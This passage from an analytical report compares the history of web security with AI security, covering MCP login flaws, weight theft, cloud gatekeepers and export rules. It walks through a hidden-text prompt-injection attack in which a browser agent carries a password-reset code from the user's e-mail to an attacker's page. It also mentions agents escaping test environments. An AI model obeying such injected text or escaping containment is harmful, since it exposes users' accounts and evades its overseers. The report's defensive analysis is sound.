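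The June 2025 change stopped a malicious server from collecting a user's token and using it at another server. The July 2026 check addresses a related attack, in which a client is tricked into sending a code from a legitimate authorization server to a malicious one. The risk is higher in MCP because one client often connects to many servers.

Login is still optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). That makes sense for a program on the user's own computer or a public weather service, but a server also works when its developer has forgotten to add a login, so nothing alerts them to the mistake. The maintainers also tell hosts to get the user's consent before running any tool, but acknowledge in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

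In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. The Stack reports that eight companies paid $350,000 each for top-level membership, which gives them influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. This arrangement is less open than the IETF's, but the maintainers who write MCP include staff from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

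### Other protocols and the standards bodies

MCP mainly connects agents to tools. Google's A2A, from 2025, lets agents pass tasks to each other, so it complements MCP more than it competes. ANP, a smaller project, also connects agents to each other.

Agents that work for other agents create an identity problem that ordinary logins do not solve. If a user allows an AI travel agent to spend $500 and it passes the hotel booking to a second agent, the hotel's server needs to check which agent is making the request, on whose behalf, and whether the $500 limit still applies. Agents do not yet have a common way to pass on such limits.

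NIST is working on agent identity but has not produced a standard. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative that February (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). By late October, it had got as far as publishing design principles on its blog (Booth, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, 2026).

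The IETF does not run MCP, but MCP's login rules depend on the IETF's work. Two of the documents those rules cite, including the one for OAuth 2.1, are still drafts. The current login rules contain many binding security requirements, but these apply only to those who choose to require a login. A separate draft, which an individual submitted to the IETF, overstates the problem by claiming that MCP has no binding security requirements. W3C hosts a community group on agent protocols, but such groups cannot issue official W3C standards.

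### What researchers found on real servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers through search engines for internet-connected machines.

| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers the researchers examined looked like tests or demonstrations, so the 40% figure overstates the harm. But one company had left an internal server open by mistake, and anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 customer records.

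The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common, on 114 servers, was that anyone could register a client with any return address:

1. An attacker registers a client and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the genuine login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the access.
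4. The authorization server sends the one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token to the victim's account.

Another flaw left 81 servers open to a downgrade attack. OAuth has a protection called PKCE, in which the client makes up a secret and sends only a fingerprint of it when the login starts. The client has to reveal the secret to redeem the login code, so a thief who steals only the code cannot use it. These servers also accepted logins with no fingerprint, or with the secret itself in place of the fingerprint. As with export-grade encryption, the strong option gave little protection because the servers still accepted a weak one.

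The 119 servers were not a random sample, because the researchers could test only servers that allowed open registration and let outsiders log in. They also did not take over real accounts. Developers make mistakes with OAuth outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. In that study, the PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. MCP therefore seems to have made a familiar problem worse, though the two samples are not strictly comparable.

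Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied MCP's public registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. An automatic scan of the code for 14,353 of them flagged 9.57% as reachable over a network without a login. About 71% of the flags that Kraishan checked by hand were correct, which brings the estimate down to about 6.8%. This is far below Zhou's 40%, mostly because Zhou and colleagues contacted servers that were live on the internet, while most registry entries offer software for people to run themselves.

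Kraishan's more worrying finding is that, of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved their network address to a different host while keeping the same name. MCP does not alert users who have already installed a server when this happens. Many of these moves were probably harmless changes of hosting company, but a criminal who bought or hijacked a popular server could do the same thing. The registry keeps no record of what each tool does, so nobody could use it to spot a malicious change.

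A third study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), tested 414 live servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Some of those servers used other kinds of login, so fewer than 91.8% were open to everyone. The tests also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, including some that gave access to databases.

### How prompt injection works

A well-written program sends a database its commands and its data separately, so the database will not run a customer's name as a command. A language model instead reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and any web pages or e-mails as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Developers can train models to ignore these instructions, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool labels acknowledges that models still cannot reliably tell an attacker's instructions from the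 user's.

Suppose a user is logged in to e-mail and asks a browser agent to summarise a product review on another site. The review page contains white text on a white background instructing the agent to find the latest password-reset code in the user's e-mail and enter it in the page's comment box. If the agent follows the instruction, the attacker can take over one of the user's accounts.

The same-origin policy, which stops one site's pages from reading another site's data, does not prevent this:

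| Action | Does the policy block it? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the review page | No, the user asked it to |
| The agent opens the e-mail site, and the browser sends the login cookie | No, the user could do the same |
| The agent reads the code in the e-mail | No, the policy restricts web pages, not whoever is using the browser |
| The agent types the code into the comment box | No, users can type what they like |
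| A script on the review page reads the e-mail directly | Yes |

The attacker does not need the last step, because the agent carries the code from one site to the other. The browser tracks which site a script came from, but once the model has read the page, nothing reliably marks which of its later decisions came from the attacker's text. To each site, the activity looks like normal use by the account's owner. Such cases also fall outside the NIST, NSA and CISA definition of a control incident.

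The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that exploits this combination, using a malicious calendar invitation, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code. Each tool may look safe alone, but MCP makes it easy to combine tools from different suppliers. A single e-mail tool that can read and send messages has all three elements, since anyone can write to the user.

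One defence is to limit what the agent can do after it has read something untrusted. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to label tools red if they expose the agent to untrusted text and blue if they take critical actions, and to keep the two apart. In the example, the agent could read the review but could not submit the comment without the user's approval. This works even if the attacker has fooled the model. But it is hard to apply to a browser agent, which reads strangers' text almost constantly and can leak a code by putting it in a web address it opens. A simpler precaution is to run the agent in a browser that is not logged in to anything, which protects the e-mail but rules out many of the tasks people want an agent for.

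MCP has its own labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", which can help a host decide when to ask the user for approval. But the server's developer writes them, so a malicious developer can label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files. The maintainers tell hosts not to trust labels from untrusted servers.

### Which mistakes are repeating?

The clearest repeated mistake is releasing features before security. MCP had no login framework for its first four months, and many operators still have no login or have set one up badly. The maintainers moved faster than the browser makers of the 1990s, with four rounds of changes in under two years. That speed may have contributed to the flaws. Zhou and colleagues think many developers built only what they needed to get a connection working while the rules kept changing.

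The web's trouble with old versions could also return. Under a policy from July 2026, the maintainers must wait at least 12 months after deprecating a feature before they remove it. Having a formal removal process is an improvement on the early web, where SSL 3.0 stayed in use for years. But the policy covers only the specification, and server operators can leave old features switched on. The open registration behind the flaw on 114 of the 119 servers still works, and the maintainers have not announced when they will remove it. How quickly operators turn it off will be a good test of whether MCP can avoid the same problem.

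The main difference from the early web is that AI companies agreed on a protocol early. Netscape also gave up control of SSL within a year or so, but only after Microsoft had published a competing protocol. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP instead of promoting rivals to it. Browsers spent years interpreting the same pages differently before their makers built a large set of shared tests. MCP's maintainers now require a matching test before a major change to the specification becomes final. These tests should reduce differences between the software kits, but they cannot detect whether an operator has left a server open.

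Prompt injection has no close equivalent in the history of web protocols, and some people argue that no protocol can fix it because the weakness is in the model. MCP's maintainers largely agree. They point out that an agent with unrestricted command-line access is vulnerable to a single injected instruction, whether or not it got that access through MCP. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that data cannot leak.

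This is right about the cause, but a protocol can still limit the damage. A token that lets an agent read e-mail but not send it would prevent an attacker from e-mailing the user's contacts, and a server can require the user's confirmation before deleting anything. Neither measure would have protected the reset code in the example, because the agent only had to read it and type it elsewhere.

Better models would help too, but probably not enough alone. If a model ignored 99% of injected instructions, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Attackers can easily make many attempts by publishing pages or sending e-mails, so an agent with access to valuable accounts needs limits that hold even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

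## Where does the web's history apply to AI security, and where does it not?

The web's history applies well to the protocols that connect AI agents to other software, but poorly to protecting model weights. Browsers and websites had to work together, outsiders could check much of what they did, and browser makers could refuse to trust companies that broke the rules without losing much themselves. Few of these conditions hold for a developer's internal security. Cloud operators come closest to the browser makers' position, but they could lose some of their largest customers by enforcing rules this way.

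### Lessons that others have drawn

The most optimistic comparison comes from CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, by Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vint Cerf of Google. Cerf co-designed TCP/IP, the basic rules for sending data across the internet. The two argue that TCP/IP beat ISO's more elaborate OSI model because it was simple, worked everywhere and belonged to no company or government. They see AI splitting into incompatible products that a few large companies control. They propose an "IETF for AI" and neutral registries to manage identifiers for models and agents.

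The web's history is more encouraging about compatibility than about security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the internet's early protocols suited a small community whose members trusted each other. Their weaknesses survived into the commercial internet, where they were much harder to remove. Simplicity helped TCP/IP spread, but when a simple protocol lacks security, its weaknesses spread just as widely. The report concludes that the chance to secure the internet's foundations had passed. That is too pessimistic, since engineers later encrypted most web traffic, although it took them about two decades.

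*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) compares the internet with telegraph and telephone networks, environmental data in the EU, and the measurement of nanomaterials (materials made of extremely small particles). It recommends rules that can change with the technology, early agreement on definitions and measurements, compliance checks, and close cooperation between engineers and regulators.

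The nanomaterials case is the most relevant to AI security. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial by the size of its particles, but laboratories used different methods to measure the particles and classified identical materials differently. A later project had to develop common methods. The US guidance on AI agents could cause the same problem, because it lets each organisation decide when an uninstructed action is "significant" enough to count as a control incident.

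The telegraph's history supports checking whether AI developers comply with security standards. Countries built a shared network on the assumption that they would keep cooperating, but in the First World War Britain cut Germany's undersea cables and intercepted a secret German telegram on cables it controlled. In *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (2025), Faveri and colleagues advise designing AI standards on the assumption that trust will break down. This is good advice for securing model weights, because outsiders mostly have to take developers' word for what they do to protect them.

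Faveri and colleagues also attribute TCP/IP's success partly to the US government, which adopted it for its own networks and favoured it in purchasing. This support helped TCP/IP regardless of its merits. An "IETF for AI" might likewise need the backing of a powerful customer.

Others doubt that the world will agree on common rules. A 2024 working paper from the Carnegie Endowment cited the history of internet governance and expected some fragmentation of global AI governance to be inevitable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and argues that the companies that learn to navigate incompatible rules will shape AI's future. But it covers how organisations such as banks and hospitals adopt AI and expressly excludes chips and data centres, so it is weak evidence against common security standards for frontier developers.

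### Testing the comparison

The web's security standards depended on five conditions:

- Systems had to work together, so a mismatch between a browser and a website could create a hole.
- Outsiders could see many violations through internet scans and public logs.
- Browser makers could act as gatekeepers by refusing to trust a certificate authority.
- Companies could patch most flaws after release.
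- Some of the harm was reversible. A website could replace a certificate, for example, though nobody could take back stolen data.

| Condition | Agent protocols | Weight security | Containment during training | Overlapping national rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do systems need to work together? | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | No, but one company may have to obey them all |
| Can outsiders see violations? | Often | Hardly ever | Only if an agent reaches their systems | They can read the rules but seldom check compliance |
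| Can a gatekeeper refuse service? | Yes, the makers of AI applications | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, each government controls its own market |
| Can someone patch flaws after release? | Yes, if server operators act | Yes, but not after a theft | Yes, but not after an escape | Yes, slowly |
| Is the harm reversible? | Partly | No | Sometimes | Mostly |

### Agent protocols

The web's history applies best to agent protocols. An agent and a server from different companies have to interpret a message the same way. Researchers have already found thousands of open MCP servers by searching the internet. The companies that make the main AI applications could refuse to connect to servers with known login flaws, much as browsers refuse bad certificates.

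AI application makers would risk losing more users by blocking a tool than browser makers do by rejecting a certificate. A website can easily replace a rejected certificate, but a user whose accounting tool stops working may have no substitute and may switch to an AI application that still connects to it. Application makers would therefore do better to start with warnings and a shared deadline.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), a proposal for redesigning the web around AI agents, describes the interests of AI companies, publishers, infrastructure providers and regulators as "structurally opposed", whereas rival browser makers at least sold the same kind of product. A news publisher that depends on advertising, for example, may not want agents to read its pages. The proposal therefore starts with steps that a single company can take without waiting for a standards body. This conflict will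 probably make it hard to agree on access to content and payment for it. It should matter much less for login security, because neither publishers nor AI companies gain when someone steals a user's access token.

### Why different internal controls rarely clash

The attack on Wikipedia worked because Wikipedia accepted a file as an image and Internet Explorer then treated it as a web page. Suppose developer A lets 20 people copy its weights and requires two approvals each time, while developer B lets 50 people copy its own but limits the speed of every outside connection. An attacker cannot exploit the difference between these controls, because they never have to interpret the same file or message. A thief who wants A's weights has to defeat A's controls, whatever B does. Using different controls may even help, because a flaw in A's access software may not exist in B's.

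Mitch and colleagues write that security rules can be imposed on an industry to strengthen weak links among interdependent companies, to prevent catastrophes, or to protect sensitive user or government data. Electricity companies are interdependent, so one careless company can bring down the others. In industries such as chemicals and nuclear power, a failure at one site can be catastrophic for outsiders even if every other company is unaffected. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a chemical site covered by the US security rules. Browsers and certificate authorities are interdependent, as electricity companies are, but weight security is closer to chemical security. In the cases Mitch and colleagues studied, industry-led rules emerged in interdependent industries, and the government usually led where failure threatened public safety. This pattern is a reason to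 doubt that developers will police each other's weight security as browser makers policed certificates.

The comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because a thief can choose among developers with similar models. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to about 19%. If all five do so, it falls to about 5%. A common minimum level of security is therefore valuable, even though developers do not have to use the same controls.

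Differences in security definitions and rules become dangerous when one organisation passes weights or responsibilities to another. If a developer labels a model "restricted" to mean that only 20 named people may use it, a hosting company that gives every engineer access to "restricted" files will let unauthorised people reach the model without breaking its own rules. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner similarly left an internet connection open. Shared definitions and handling rules would help most at these handovers.

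Different labels can also hide a developer's weak security. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and RAND's SL3 sound alike, but only SL3 is meant to stop insiders in general. A customer who treated them as equivalent would overestimate the protection ASL-3 provides. A common audit could make developers' security comparable without requiring every company to use the same controls.

### Containment during training

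Two developers' test environments don't have to be compatible, but an agent that escapes from one can harm strangers. The closest precedent predates the web. In 1988, a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day, and Morris could not stop it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that AI differs from the internet because developers can test it in isolation and have more control over its deployment. The incidents of 2026 weakened the claim about isolation, since several test environments were less isolated than their operators believed. The claim about control is better supported. An agent usually runs on machines its operator controls, and UK AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. The operator would lose that control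 if an agent copied its own weights to another computer.

Outsiders can see much less of AI security incidents than of web security incidents. A certificate for a fake website has to appear in a browser to be useful, but an agent's failed attempt to escape may leave traces only in the developer's records. Even the first two companies Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

Developers could borrow one idea from certificate logs by publishing a hash (a short fingerprint) of each day's test records. An investigator could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the records, and publishing it would not reveal their contents. The hash would not expose anything the developer had failed to record, so outside inspections would still be necessary.

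### Do overlapping national rules weaken security?

According to Faveri and colleagues, companies are unsure which AI rules to follow and whom to hire to check compliance. There is also no authoritative guide to how meeting one framework's requirements counts towards another's. This burdens small firms most, so the complaint is weaker coming from frontier developers, who can afford large legal teams.

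Different rules are often harmless for security because a company can follow the strictest one. For example, a developer that reports every security breach within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually also meet the longer deadlines in California and the EU Code. The developer has more forms to fill in, but this doesn't make its model weights easier to steal.

A developer cannot satisfy two conflicting laws by following the stricter one. For example, one government might demand technical details of a theft that another had classified. Separate testing rules could also require a developer to give several governments their own copies of an unreleased model, and each copy would be another target for thieves. Governments could avoid this by accepting each other's tests or by testing the model on the developer's machines.

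Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) warn in *Governing Through the Cloud* that oversight of computing in one country could drive AI work to countries with less oversight. Moving a large training operation is expensive, but a developer could choose a lenient country for its next data centre.

The case for accepting fragmentation is therefore sound for most rules about how people use AI, but much weaker for definitions of incidents and the handling of model weights that cross borders. Governments could agree on those two issues without settling their broader disagreements about AI.

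### Who could do the browser makers' job?

A useful gatekeeper needs evidence of violations, something valuable to withhold, and enough independence to withhold it. Each of the four main candidates lacks at least one of these.

| Candidate | What it can observe | What it can withhold | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data-centre operators | The customer's identity, the computing used and the general type of work | Computing and hosting | A very large customer, sometimes one it has invested in |
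| Chip makers | Who buys the chips and, with suitable hardware, which software they start with | New chips and technical support | Sales, possibly to a competitor |
| Government buyers | Whatever the contract lets them inspect | Contracts and approval for official use | Access to some of the best models |
| Insurers | Audit results, answers to questionnaires and past claims | Cover, or a lower price for it | Premiums |

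Cloud operators are the strongest candidates because frontier training and large-scale use both need huge amounts of computing power. Heim and colleagues argue that operators could help protect weights, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Billing and technical data can indicate whether a customer is training a large model. Without access to the customer's code and data, though, an operator cannot tell which data went into the model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, and it probably could not check most of the customer's staff vetting or internal approvals. It can more easily secure its own buildings and machines, which often hold the weights.

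The larger obstacle is that cloud operators have a financial reason to keep developers with poor security. Heim and colleagues describe relevant workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They also note that OpenAI has worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, while some developers run their own data centres. An operator that dropped a developer might lose it to a rival cloud, and a company is unlikely to cut off its own AI division.

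A law that applied to every operator would reduce this problem. In 2023, the US government began to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers under an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to call again on 8 December for cloud providers to be legally required to screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. The proposal is part of an effort to curb harmful AI development by US rivals, so it would not necessarily make American developers protect their weights better. But it could establish the reporting channels that a security rule would need.

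The US government already uses chip sales in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains an export rule that took effect on 19 November. Sellers need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is a total performance score of 12 million, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work among them.

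A similar rule could require buyers to meet a Security Level before they receive new chips. The seller would need an outside auditor's certificate, because it cannot inspect every customer's security itself. The threat of withholding chips would have the most force while developers urgently needed the next generation of them, and it would weaken after delivery, since a developer can keep using chips it already owns.

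The history of TCP/IP shows that government purchasing has a better record than its small share of the market might suggest. But a buyer that badly needs a product may not wait for a secure one. Mitch and colleagues found that when the US programme for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services. An agency that depended on a leading model for intelligence work would face similar pressure.

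Insurers are the weakest candidates at present. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that encouraging insurance could give companies a stronger financial reason to consider public safety. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there is no public record of thefts of frontier model weights. A developer also has little reason to insure against harm to others unless a court can make it pay for that harm or a law requires the insurance.

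*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a new gatekeeper. A government commission would license private bodies to set security and safety standards, and developers could choose to seek certification from them. Certified developers would get a safe harbour from some lawsuits, which the private body could revoke if they broke the rules. States could use this system without each writing its own detailed standards.

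Under the proposal, certifiers can withhold the safe harbour, but this matters to developers only if they face serious liability without it. Certifiers that compete for customers may also become lenient, much as websites could once choose a careless certificate authority. Browser makers solved that problem by policing the authorities. For AI, the government commission would have to police the certifiers, with enough staff to inspect developers itself and not just read the certifiers' reports.

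### Government demands, then and now

In the 1990s, US export rules led companies to add weak encryption to their products, and attackers could still exploit it in 2015. In 2026 the US government again used export controls on software, this time to restrict Anthropic's models. After the government moved abruptly against Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft's president complained that it was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*).

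Government requests to test an AI model for 30 days or delay its launch resemble the encryption export rules mostly in legal terms. The export rules made companies weaken their products, whereas these requests leave the model unchanged. Such a request creates a lasting risk only if an agency keeps a copy of the weights or permanent access to the model. A secret way for officials to bypass a model's safeguards would be much closer to export-grade encryption, because criminals could discover it too.

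Government access can also damage trust abroad. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed extensive American surveillance of global communications. Faveri and colleagues write that European governments then sped up work on data protection, and China pushed harder for its own digital infrastructure and standards. The NSA's director now decides which AI models count as "covered", through a largely secret process. Foreign customers may therefore suspect that the tests serve intelligence purposes, even if they don't. Publishing the rules for storing and deleting test copies would address part of that concern without revealing the tests.

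### Weights that nobody can recall

Old versions of SSL stayed in use for years, but website operators could switch them off and browser makers could block connections that used them. No one can withdraw model weights this way once a developer publishes them or a thief copies them. The developer can release a safer version, but anyone with a copy of the old one can keep running it on their own machines.

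The two cases also differ in who is harmed. A website that kept SSL 3.0 mainly endangered itself and its visitors, so it had some reason to upgrade. Someone who uses a copied model to attack hospitals has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and the hospitals cannot make them. Cloud operators could refuse to run a model known to be stolen, as Heim and colleagues suggest for unlicensed models, but they would first have to recognise it, and their refusal would not affect a state with its own data centres.

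Old weights may become less dangerous for cyberattacks as defenders get better models, which they can use to find and fix the software flaws an older model could exploit. But fixing software does little to reduce the danger from a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because it doesn't protect people from disease.

This difference limits how far AI developers can follow the web's practice of releasing a product first and fixing it later. Google could wait about five years after the first logging standard before making Chrome require logging for all new certificates, because the requirement still protected later connections. But a developer that secures its weights five years after a theft protects only the models it has trained since then.
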